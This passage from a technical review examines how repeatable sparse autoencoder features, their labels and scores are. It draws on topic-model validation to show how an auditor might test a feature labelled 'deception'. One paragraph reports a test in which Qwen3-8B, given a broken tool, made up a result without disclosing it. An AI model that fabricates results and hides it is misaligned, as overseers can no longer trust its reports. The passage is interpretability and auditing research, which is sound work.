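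Aligned training improved the reconstruction of penalised SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B at every dictionary size tested. It also reduced dead features from about 20% to almost none in SAEs with 4,096 features. On Gemma, with 65,000 features, aligned runs were closer to each other throughout training than ordinary runs were. Brzozowski and Chung report this as a curve of average distances, so a reviewer can't tell from it how many more features would reappear. Part of the gain may come from having fewer dead features, since a feature that never becomes active is unlikely to move towards a counterpart in another run.

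### When an SAE has only one answer

The remedies so far were mostly judged by comparing decoder vectors, but two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still represent the same activation with different features. In the earlier example with three decoder vectors, two pairs of features each rebuilt the activation $(2.2, 1.6)$ exactly. The active features a reviewer sees would therefore depend on the encoder.

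Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when this cannot happen. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same decoder vectors and activation strengths, apart from order and sign. Their main condition limits how much features can overlap. Take any two sets of features that are active on observed inputs, and let $v$ be any vector of strengths that uses only features from those sets. For some small $\delta$, the dictionary $D$ must satisfy

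$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \le \|Dv\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|^2.$$

To see why this helps, suppose two sets of strengths, $z$ and $z'$, rebuild the same activation with errors of length at most $\epsilon$. The vectors $Dz$ and $Dz'$ are then at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Applying the left-hand inequality to $v = z - z'$ gives

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.36$, the strengths can differ by at most 0.25. In the three-vector example, both errors are zero but the strengths differ, so no $\delta$ below 1 satisfies the condition.

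The theorem extends this to runs that learn their dictionaries separately, but it must also assume that features occur in varied combinations and that their strengths vary enough within each combination. Real concepts can break the first assumption. If an SAE had one feature for the word "short" and another for words that start with S, the first would never be active without the second. Absorption occurs in this situation, which the theorem does not cover.

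Nelson and colleagues turn the theory into three changes to a TopK SAE. They allow negative strengths, so one feature can serve two opposite directions. They add a penalty on overlap between features that are likely to be active together. Finally, they replace the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features:

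| | Cosine of matched decoder vectors | Jaccard overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| And overlap penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| And five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The simplest change helped most. The full version was less repeatable than plain TopK on both measures, and this was also true on DINOv2. No version in the table improved both reconstruction and agreement between runs.

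On simulated data, by contrast, the full version reached an average cosine of 0.999, compared with 0.606 for TopK. But about half the strengths in that data were negative, which TopK cannot represent, so the comparison favoured the new design. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem on real models is finding a good solution, because the five-step encoder can produce accurate reconstructions.

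### Solving for the strengths of each activation

*Beyond SAEs*, from October 2026, goes further and removes the encoder. An encoder has to estimate the strengths in a single step, which is hard when features overlap. Suppose the activation is again $(2.2, 1.6)$ and the dictionary contains only $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The correct strengths are 1 and 2. An encoder that takes the inner product with each vector gets 2.2 and 2.6, because each result includes part of the other feature. Training can correct this for two features but not exactly for thousands of features in 768 dimensions, so the decoder learns from the wrong strengths.

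The new method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), works out the strengths separately for each activation:

1. Start with every strength at zero. Adjust the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error, subtract a small sparsity penalty and set any negative values to zero. Repeat this 30 times.
2. Keep the features that are still active and refit their strengths without the penalty, which had made them too small.
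3. Update the dictionary, with an extra penalty on very similar features that are active on the same input.

The last two steps matter because the first step alone left 9,767 of 12,288 features dead on Pythia-160M. Refitting brought that number to zero but left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty then removed.

The penalty lowered the average cosine between runs from 0.84 to 0.81, but near-duplicate features had inflated the higher figure by giving each feature more chances of a match. When the experimenters removed near-duplicates with a strict filter, the average for the SAE without the penalty fell to 0.79. Comparisons of remedies should therefore count duplicates as well as matches.

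The main experiment covered two image models and two language models, each with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The seeds changed both the starting values and the order of the data, which is a harder test than most earlier studies used. Averaged over the four models, the cosine similarity between matched decoder vectors was 0.84, and the correlation between their activation strengths was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the averages for six other SAE designs.

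But that average includes some weak competitors. Compared with the best competitor on each measure, the gains shrink to 1.9% and 13.3%. They also come mostly from the image models. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL's correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary penalised SAE. The benefit is much clearer for the largest dictionaries on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. About 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a penalised SAE.

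These results may also help explain a disagreement about the older designs. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less repeatable than penalised SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the opposite, as Brzozowski and Chung note. In *Beyond SAEs*, the correlation was higher for penalised SAEs on Pythia-160M (0.76 against 0.69) but higher for TopK on CLIP (0.63 against 0.53). The ranking seems to depend on the model, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that either design is more repeatable.

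ConSDL also recovered nearly all the true concepts in 16 simulated settings, including some with very uneven concept frequencies. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated with recovery, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for strengths. This gives some support to using repeatability as a rough guide to correctness. But the simulated concepts occurred independently, and each activation was an exact sum of them, so the errors that correlated concepts cause could not appear.

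### What the remedies cost

| | Agreement between runs | Reconstruction | Training time | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | Worse than TopK when runs start apart | Slightly worse on DINOv2, much worse on Pythia | Adds a clustering step | Pythia-160m |
| Aligned training | Better, by an unclear amount | Better | About the same | Gemma 2 2B |
| Identifiable SAE, one-step encoder | Somewhat better | Slightly worse | About the same | Pythia-160M |
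| Identifiable SAE, five-step encoder | Slightly worse | Better | Extra encoder steps | Pythia-160M |
| ConSDL | Better on image models, about level with the best competitor on Pythia | Similar | About 10 times as long | Pythia-160M |

The entry for archetypal SAEs on Pythia comes from Brzozowski and Chung. They found that archetypal SAEs explained 75.8% of the variance, compared with 93.7% for ordinary SAEs.

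There is much less evidence about labels. Brzozowski and Chung found a correlation of 0.32 between a feature's inner product and its label score in existing SAEs. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and it doesn't show that forcing the inner product to 1 makes features easier to label. A feature that can have negative strengths may also need two labels, one for each direction. In *Beyond SAEs*, this design did badly at recognising image classes from a single feature, scoring 0.24 on both image models, while the other designs scored between 0.42 and 0.52.

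ConSDL tends to find narrower features. A penalised SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five that responded to details such as bottle necks and bubbles. Narrow features may be easier to describe accurately. But a reviewer who searches for "deception" might find several partial features and have to check them all.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than those that developers deploy. Gemma 2 2B has only a few billion parameters, and the largest dictionary trained on it here had 65,000 features, while the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million. *Beyond SAEs* states that its gains may not extend to larger models. Its method is also slow to use after training. With the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M, it took 8.2 microseconds per token, compared with 0.37 for TopK. These figures exclude the time spent running the language model itself, so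 the relative difference in total time would be smaller.

A reviewer could train about ten TopK SAEs in the time it takes to train one ConSDL dictionary, then count how often the "deception" feature reappears. That seems the better use of the time when a judgement depends on one feature, because a single run of a more repeatable method still doesn't show whether that feature would reappear. Aligned training is easier to recommend, since it adds almost no computation and can be used for all ten runs. Those runs should use different random starting values and data orders.

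## Measuring variation in labels and their scores

Ten runs give the reviewer ten dictionaries to label, but a label can change even when the dictionary stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues labelled the same SAE features several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. One feature came from an SAE trained on Apertus-8B, an open Swiss language model. The explainer described this feature as titles, headings and introductory sentences when the example passages came from a large mixed collection of texts, as passive constructions when they came from Wikipedia, and as assembly language when they came from computer code.

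Five parts of the procedure can affect a label or its score:

- the corpus, which is the collection of texts that supplies the example passages
- the draw, which is the random choice of passages from that corpus
- the explainer
- the wording, which can differ between labels that mean the same thing
- the scorer

Van der Ben and colleagues used four corpora, five draws, two explainers (Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and three paraphrases of each label, but only one scorer, Gemini Flash. Most of the experiments used one BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and another with 65,536 features on Apertus-8B.

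### Four ways to score a label

The study compared four scores, all of which use a language model as the scorer:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts activation strengths from the label, as GPT-4 did for neurons. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
- Detection: the scorer picks out the active passages, as in the simple test described earlier. It normally receives ten passages with strong activity and ten random ones with none. If it recognises three of the active passages and rejects all the inactive ones, the score is $(0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65$. Chance gives 0.5.
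- Fuzzing: the software marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chance again gives 0.5.
- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the label, and the software ranks the passages by the feature's activation strength. The score is high if the concept appears only at the top of the ranking. If it appears in the passages ranked 1 and 3 and nowhere else, the score is the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

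### How much of a score belongs to the feature

Suppose the reviewer redraws the examples five times and gets five scores for each of 250 features. Some of the variation is between features, because some have better labels than others. The rest is within features, because the same feature gets a different score each time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that lies between features:

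$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

If the variance is 0.04 between features and 0.06 within them, the ICC is $0.04/0.10 = 0.40$. Van der Ben and colleagues follow a convention in which a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything higher is good. An ICC of 0.40 makes individual comparisons risky. For example, two features might have long-run average scores that differ by 0.2, which is the standard deviation between features. If the reviewer scores each feature once and the errors follow a bell curve, the worse feature will score higher about 28% of the time.

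These are the study's results, with Pythia-160M before the slash and Apertus-8B after it:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

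Simulation and purity had no measurable reliability when the examples were redrawn. Detection was the most reliable score overall, although its reliability was also poor when the draw or the corpus changed. Fuzzing was more reliable than detection across new draws, but it was the only score that rewording made unreliable. Fuzzing averages were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, so there may have been little real difference between features to measure.

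A low value in the corpus row is not always a fault, because a feature may respond to something that occurs mainly in code. But that explanation is much less convincing for two collections of general web text, and reliability was also poor between them.

A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it can fall below zero when something shifts the scores of all features together, and that seems to have happened here. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the software had chosen passages independently for each of the 239 features, the differences between draws should have almost cancelled out in the average. The averages on Apertus rose and fell in nearly the same pattern as those on Pythia. Perhaps each draw took passages from the same positions in every feature's ranking, but the paper does not discuss this.

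The shift explains only part of the problem. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing it would raise the ICC for simulation and purity on Pythia to about 0.12, which is still poor.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Someone who uses an SAE rarely needs the average score of all its features. More often, they pick out the features with the best scores for closer study. To see whether a new draw would give the same selection, one can compare the two lists of the $k$ highest-scoring features by their Jaccard overlap, $J$. For two random lists from $N$ features, the overlap would be about

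$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{J_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Suppose two top-10 lists from 250 features have two features in common. Together they contain 18 different features, so $J = 2/18 = 0.111$. The chance value is $10/490 = 0.020$, and the lift is about 5.4. This is well above chance, but eight of the ten features changed, and identical lists would have a lift of 49.

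Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating a lift of at least 2 as a pass. This is lenient because two lists that share only one feature have a lift of 2.6, and two random lists would share at least one feature about a third of the time. Averaging the lift over many pairs of draws, as they recommend, makes passing by chance less likely.

The average detection score can stay stable while the ranking of features changes. If one feature scores 0.7 and another 0.5, and they swap scores in the next draw, their ranking reverses but the average is still 0.6. Over the five draws on Apertus, the average stayed between 0.599 and 0.604, but the top-10 lists agreed only about as much as expected by chance, with a lift of 0.99.

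Detection scores are also coarse. With 20 passages, one different answer from the scorer changes the score by 0.05. The standard deviation of the scores within a draw was only about 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer can move a feature past many others. Many features must also tie, which may explain why the two explainers on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75 for their detection scores but shared only one feature in their top-10 lists (a lift of 2.56).

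A tool that shows only labels above a certain score could therefore list the "deception" feature after one draw and omit it after the next.

### Pipeline choices and SAE design

Researchers use label scores to argue that one SAE design is easier to interpret than another. To see whether the scores can support this, van der Ben and colleagues also scored features from a Matryoshka SAE and a standard penalised SAE on each model. They then estimated what percentage of the variance came from each source, again with Pythia first:

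| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together accounted for far more of the variation in every score than the SAE design did, on both models. (This comparison uses figures from the paper's appendix. The percentages in the main text differ somewhat but lead to the same conclusion.) If two papers use different corpora and draws, a difference between their label scores is weak evidence about their SAEs.

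The percentages add up to about 100 without a share for differences between features, so they don't show how much of a feature's score is noise. The SAE's design seemed to matter more in one case, detection on Apertus, where the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.619. But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.617 in the experiment that compared explainers, with the same corpus and Gemini Flash as the explainer, so even this difference may come from the procedure.

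The study used only Gemini Flash as a scorer, so it can't show how much the choice of scorer matters, although earlier work found that smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them easier for it to score consistently. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for detection on Pythia stayed high at 0.87, but the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

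Each condition included only 100 to 267 features from one layer of each model, and the researchers did not test every combination of choices, so the percentages are approximate. The simulation score is also less clear than the others. The paper describes it as a prediction for every token, but the prompt in the appendix specifies one number per text, which would leave far fewer points for the correlation. The detection evidence seems more solid.

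### Similar labels with different scores

A reviewer who checks only whether repeated labels resemble each other can miss large differences in their scores. For one feature in Pythia, all five draws produced almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score stayed at 0.65. Since the label barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the difference in simulation scores to the passages used for scoring.

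They measured the similarity of labels by converting each one into a vector and taking the cosine between vectors. On Pythia, labels from different draws were more similar on average (0.89) than labels from different explainers (0.85), but their simulation, detection and purity scores were much less reliable.

A high cosine does not guarantee that the labels mean similar things. The labels about titles, passive constructions and assembly language belonged to a set with an average cosine of 0.81. Vectors for short descriptions may share a large common component, like the decoder vectors with a shared offset in the earlier example. For a feature that matters, reading the labels is safer than relying on the cosine, though neither method shows whether a label is true.

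### Using several draws and explainers

As with SAE runs, averaging over $m$ independent draws divides the variance within features by $m$. In the earlier example, five draws would raise the ICC from 0.40 to

$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.06/5} = 0.77.$$

Less reliable scores need far more draws. To reach an ICC of 0.75, detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Using more passages in each draw should also help, because a single answer would then change the score less. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw as the basic check that takes the fewest resources, and their reporting checklist includes the number of draws.

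For a single feature, it helps to separate changes in the label from changes in the test. The reviewer could collect five labels for the "deception" feature from each of two explainers, then score all ten on the same large set of passages, which should include transcripts from the safety test. If every label mentions lying, the description is at least repeatable. If half mention lying and half mention broken contracts, the reviewer should keep both descriptions rather than pick the one with the highest score. At the price given earlier, writing ten labels costs a fraction of a cent.

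Another approach is to write the label without example passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its decoder vector alone. The label then no longer depends on which passages are drawn, but testing how well it predicts the feature's activity would still require passages.

### Fixed vocabularies

Repeated labels are hard to compare when the explainer words them freely, because "lying", "dishonesty" and "deceptive statements" may or may not count as the same answer. The explainer could instead choose from a fixed list of names.

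Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested this on language models' explanations of their own decisions. The models either matched a client with a financial advisor or rated the risk of a prompt, then named the three factors that had influenced them most. The researchers repeated the queries and counted how many of the three positions changed. With free wording, 93% of positions changed in the advisor task and 86% in the risk task. With a fixed list of 18 client details or eight risk categories, 24% changed in each task.

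Part of this improvement comes from how changes were counted, because a paraphrase counted as a change when the wording was unrestricted. Chance agreement is a smaller concern, since a random choice from eight names would repeat only one time in eight. The study covers what models report about themselves, not their internal features, so it only indirectly supports using fixed lists to label SAE features.

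A repeated explanation can also be wrong. Pawar and colleagues changed one factor at a time and measured how often the decision changed. In 58% of the advisor cases, a factor missing from the model's explanation mattered more than at least one of the three factors listed in it.

A fixed list can also hide a concept that nobody thought to include. If the list contains "deception" but not "broken contracts", the explainer may label a feature about contracts "deception". The list therefore needs a "none of these" option. It also seems sensible to collect free descriptions first and use the fixed list only to count how often the descriptions agree.

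### Tools that describe activations directly

Some newer tools don't use a dictionary of features. An activation oracle (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The reviewer could give it the activations from the suspicious answer and ask whether the model was being deceptive. The reviewer wouldn't need to match features between runs, but the oracle's answer could still change when the reviewer repeated the question.

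Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured this with models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without naming it. They asked each of four oracles for the word 20 times per case, in 6,000 cases, and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. At a standard setting, a correct answer had a higher share than an incorrect one 72% to 89% of the time. The confidence that an oracle stated as a number was almost useless. In one example, an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, but agreement among its repeated answers was 75% for the correct one and 10% for the incorrect one.

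However, agreement depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. For the oracle on Gemma 2 9B, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 61 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3 and 5 points at 1.5. Accuracy was about 22% at the lower temperature and 21% at the higher one. The lower temperature made the oracle give the same answer more often without making it more accurate, much as fixing the seed does for an SAE.

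Choosing from a fixed list of 20 possible words raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%, from between 22% and 43% with free answers. Random guessing from the list would give 5%. Almost all the wrong free answers had named none of the 20 words, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In about a quarter of the cases where none of the 20 free answers contained the secret word, choosing from the list still found it. But the list always contained the right answer, which a reviewer looking for an unknown problem could not guarantee.

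The phrasing of the question also matters. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a model that had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Jo took activations from 16 responses at the point where the model recommended walking, and gave them to an oracle. The oracle answered correctly for 2 of the 16 when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", for 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and for 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" All three questions used the same activations, and the oracle's answers involved no random sampling.

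The same oracle returned "drive" in 19 of 23 cases when given activations from unrelated prompts. That answer was therefore weak evidence about the model under study, even when the oracle returned it repeatedly. The sample was small and covered one model and one task, but a reviewer can easily run the same control. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against another bias by presenting the two options in both orders and averaging the results.

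*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce invented answers by improving training. According to Torrielli and colleagues, the method also samples several answers and keeps only those with enough agreement. This filter may favour vague answers, which are easy to repeat. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to check and that oracles often invented details when pushed to be specific.

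Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without being given a question. One model writes the description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from it, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. Anthropic researchers have used NLAs to audit models before release, including Claude Opus 4.8. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained each main version of their NLA with three seeds. In one test, Qwen3-8B, the model under study, did clerical tasks with a broken tool and made up a result without disclosing it. Bazzani and Mossing checked whether the NLA's descriptions indicated that the result was made up.

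This test is close to what the reviewer needs, but Bazzani and Mossing did not use it to compare versions because it had "very large seed noise". They sampled 48 descriptions for each case, so random variation between descriptions probably wasn't the main cause of the noise. Asking one NLA for more descriptions would not reveal this problem, because all the descriptions would come from the same training run.

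## Validating what a label claims

A label can be wrong even if it comes back from every draw, explainer and training run. The statistics show only that certain words tend to occur together, or that a feature tends to be active on certain passages. Calling the feature "deception" adds an easily missed claim about measurement, that more activity means more deception. *Topic models do not model topics* warns that lists of words invite apophenia (seeing meaningful patterns in random material) and confirmation bias. A reviewer already looking for dishonesty is at risk of both.

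A high label score does not justify the claim either, as the "treacherous turns" feature showed. A scorer can separate passages about liars from passages about cooking equally well with the label "deception" or "text about lying". The test needs other kinds of text to show which label is right:

| | The model is honest | The model deceives the user |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions lying | A summary of a fraud trial | A promise never to lie, followed by an invented figure |
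| The text does not mention lying | A bread recipe | A false report that all the software tests passed |

A feature for the subject of lying would be active in the top row, and a feature for the model's own deception would be active in the right-hand column. The fraud trial and the false test report are the most informative cases because the fraud trial would activate only the first feature and the false test report only the second.

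Topics raise the same problem. If a topic's main words are "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient", a researcher could call it "healthcare" or "medical research". *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) points out that these two labels have very different implications. In a study of how donations from drug companies affect politicians' speeches, the label would determine which subject the donations appear to promote.

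### How social scientists validate topics

Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010), in *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, judged a topic model of legislative speeches by five kinds of validity. Each has a counterpart for a feature labelled "deception":

| Validity | Question about a topic | Question about the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Do its texts share a meaning, and does it relate sensibly to other topics? | Do the passages that activate it all involve deception? |
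| Convergent | Does it agree with existing measures of the same thing? | Does it agree with a classifier trained on known lies? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Is it inactive on fiction, role-play and honest mistakes? |
| Predictive | Does it respond to outside events as expected? | Does it predict deception in new cases? |
| Hypothesis | Can researchers use it to test their theories? | Is it more active when the model has a reason to lie? |

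Few researchers check all five. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 789 studies from 2004 to early 2022 that applied topic models to material relevant to the social sciences. They listed every procedure that a study presented as validation and found 445. Merging duplicates and close relatives left 138. They then dropped the rarest, which left 32, and sorted these into eight groups:

| Group | What researchers do | Share of studies |
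|---|---|---|
| Model comparison | Fit several models or settings and compare them | 61.2% |
| Internal qualitative inspection | Label topics, interpret them or read their documents | 54.2% |
| Error rates | Compare the output with known answers, often from human coders | 44.5% |
| Downstream tasks | Use the topics for something else, such as a regression | 40.6% |
| Information-theory measures | Calculate perplexity or similar measures | 24.2% |
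| External qualitative inspection | Compare the topics with theory, events or separate human coding | 22.4% |
| Distinctiveness of top words | Calculate coherence or similar scores | 22.3% |
| Similarity and distance | Measure how close topics, documents or words are | 8.4% |

Some of these procedures provide little validation. In 310 studies, the researchers counted labelling the topics as validation, although the label is what needs checking. Only 51 studies reported reading the top documents. Validation may be weaker in the field as a whole, because the search found only papers that used a word beginning with "valid". The percentages are approximate. In a reliability check, the two coders agreed about model comparison only 62.5% of the time, little better than chance. They traced the disagreement to one procedure and recoded it.

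Validation practice did not converge over time. The average study combined methods from about three groups, with no clear upward trend. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues also used entropy to measure how varied the combinations were, and found that it stayed about the same for a decade. Entropy would have fallen if researchers had settled on a few standard pairs of methods. Researchers also have no standard form for reporting what they checked.

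The review suggests that a single standard may not suit all topic models, because different models of the same texts can be useful for different purposes. That seems reasonable for exploratory work, but a reviewer who says a feature measures deception is making a specific claim that could be false, so the tests have to fit that claim.

The choice of test can also change which model a researcher uses. Bernhard, Teuffenbach and Boomgaarden (2023), in *Topic Model Validation Methods and their Impact on Model Selection and Evaluation*, fitted topic models to 218,471 press releases from Austrian political parties. They compared two LDA models with two from Top2Vec, a method that groups documents by their embeddings:

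| | LDA, 40 topics | LDA, 50 topics | Top2Vec, 30 topics | Top2Vec, 63 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder words that people found | 24.2% | 18.0% | 84.4% | 75.1% |
| Topics with one clear meaning | 32.5% | 30.0% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Correlation of the unemployment topic with official unemployment | −0.35 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Both LDA models had nearly perfect coherence scores, so a researcher who looked only at coherence would have trusted either one, but would have rejected both after running the intruder test. The Top2Vec model with 30 topics did better on the intruder test than the one with 63, but slightly worse on a reading of the documents, and the unemployment figures showed no clear difference between them.

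This is better evidence about validation than about LDA. In the human tests for *ProxAnn*, a different LDA program did at least as well as two newer methods, so the Austrian LDA models may have been unusually poor.

Bernhard and colleagues recommend describing what a good model would look like before fitting any, setting a pass mark for each test, and validating the model with different tests from those used to choose it. The reviewer can do the same by first writing down which results would rule out the label "deception", then choosing the feature using one set of transcripts and testing it on another.

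### Reading examples, including the ones a feature misses

In the Austrian study, one researcher read ten press releases for each topic and summarised each in a word or two before looking for a label that covered all ten. This order makes it harder to settle on an attractive label and then read every document as an example of it. Some topics turned out to combine two subjects, such as health policy and voluntary work.

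Reading documents can greatly improve a label. Political scientists showed this with a 100-topic model of about 164,000 Facebook posts by US senators. For 20 of the topics, they compared labels by researchers who had read 50 posts per topic with labels by assistants who had seen only word lists. The researchers called one topic "Student Loan/Debt" where the assistants called it "Economy", and another "Military Sexual Assault" where the assistants called it "Military Affairs".

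Crowd workers then saw a post with four labels, three of them for the topics most strongly associated with the post, and had to pick out the fourth. When all the labels concerned domestic policy, they succeeded 70.3% of the time with the careful labels and 49.0% with the others, compared with 25% for guessing. The topics were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the labels.

Reading the passages that activate an SAE feature is not enough to validate its label. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" is active on 20 out of 100 known lies and on nothing else. Every active passage would be a lie, so the label would look perfect, even though the feature misses 80% of the lies. To find the missed lies, the reviewer has to collect examples of deception without looking at the feature, then check how many activate it.

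### Intruders and near misses

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word intrusion test, which Girrbach and Akata later gave to a language model. In the original version, people see a topic's five most probable words mixed with one intruder and try to pick out the intruder. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If the topic has no clear meaning, they have to guess. The intruder is improbable in the topic but probable in another, so people can't identify it just because it is a rare word.

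A second test, topic intrusion, checks whether the topics suit a document. People see its title, its opening sentences and four topics, three of which have a high probability in the document.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen text best but did worst on word intrusion. LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases. Better prediction did not mean clearer topics. But the test may have been unfair to the correlated model, because its intruders could come from closely related topics, making them harder to spot.

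In another test from the study of senators' posts, accuracy also depended on how similar the wrong answers were to the right one. Workers saw a post and picked the best of four labels. With the careful labels, they were right 96.4% of the time when the three wrong labels all concerned military or foreign affairs, but 78.8% of the time when the wrong labels were other domestic topics. The researchers also included a deliberately bad topic model, stopped after one round of fitting. Its topics looked reasonable at first glance, but it scored worst on all the word tests.

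The usual detection test for SAE features compares active passages with random ones, which is the easy version. If the "deception" feature is active on ten out of ten lies and on none of ten random passages, it separates them perfectly. If the reviewer replaces the random passages with near misses and the feature is active on eight of those, the score falls to $(1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6$, barely above chance. Useful near misses for this label include:

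- a story in which a character lies
- a con artist's lines, which the model writes because the user asked for a role-play
- a wrong answer that the model gives because it does not know the right one
- advice on how to recognise fraud
- sarcasm, where the words are false but mislead nobody

Pairs with the same wording are especially useful. For example, the model might write "The car has never been in an accident" as a line in a play, and write the same sentence to a buyer after reading the car's accident report. Because the words are identical, any difference in the feature's activity comes from the context. The reviewer can also give a scorer passages where the feature is active, along with several competing labels, such as "deception", "fiction" and "discussion of dishonesty", and ask which label fits best.

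### What coherence scores reward

Human tests take time, so developers of topic models mostly rely on coherence scores. The usual one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words, it is

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)},$$

where each $P$ is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain the word or the pair. Suppose two words each occur in 10% of the stretches. If they occur together in 1%, as they would by chance, the NPMI is 0. If they occur together in 5%, it is 0.54, and if they never occur apart, it is 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

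*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics from neural topic models. None had systematically tested coherence with people. It then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One neural model clearly scored highest on NPMI. People were better at finding the intruder words in that model's topics but rated LDA's topics higher.

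To measure how often coherence misleads, they repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and compared the sets as if they came from different models. Depending on the coherence score and the human test, between 19% and 48% of the significant differences in coherence did not correspond to a meaningful difference in human judgments.

One reason is that coherence favours specialised vocabulary. A topic of stock-market abbreviations, such as "otc", "qtr" and "nyse", had an NPMI of 0.56, but people rated it 1.6 out of 3. A topic with "medicaid", "hospitals" and "uninsured" had an NPMI of only 0.13, although 96% of people found the intruder.

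Coherence can still help to find bad topics, because it was positively correlated with human judgments in every comparison (0.17 to 0.48). Human judgments of word lists also have limits. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", although the topic accurately described the newspaper's property listings. Conversely, Tan and D'Souza (2025), in *Toward Purpose-oriented Topic Model Evaluation enabled by Large Language Models*, note that a topic made up entirely of colour names would be coherent but would do little to organise documents.

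The LDA scores in the Austrian study also look doubtful. They were above 0.96 for every model with at least ten topics, which would mean that the top words almost never occurred apart. The LDA model that Hoyle and colleagues fitted to Wikipedia averaged 0.156. The Austrian study may have calculated the score differently.

### Language models as judges

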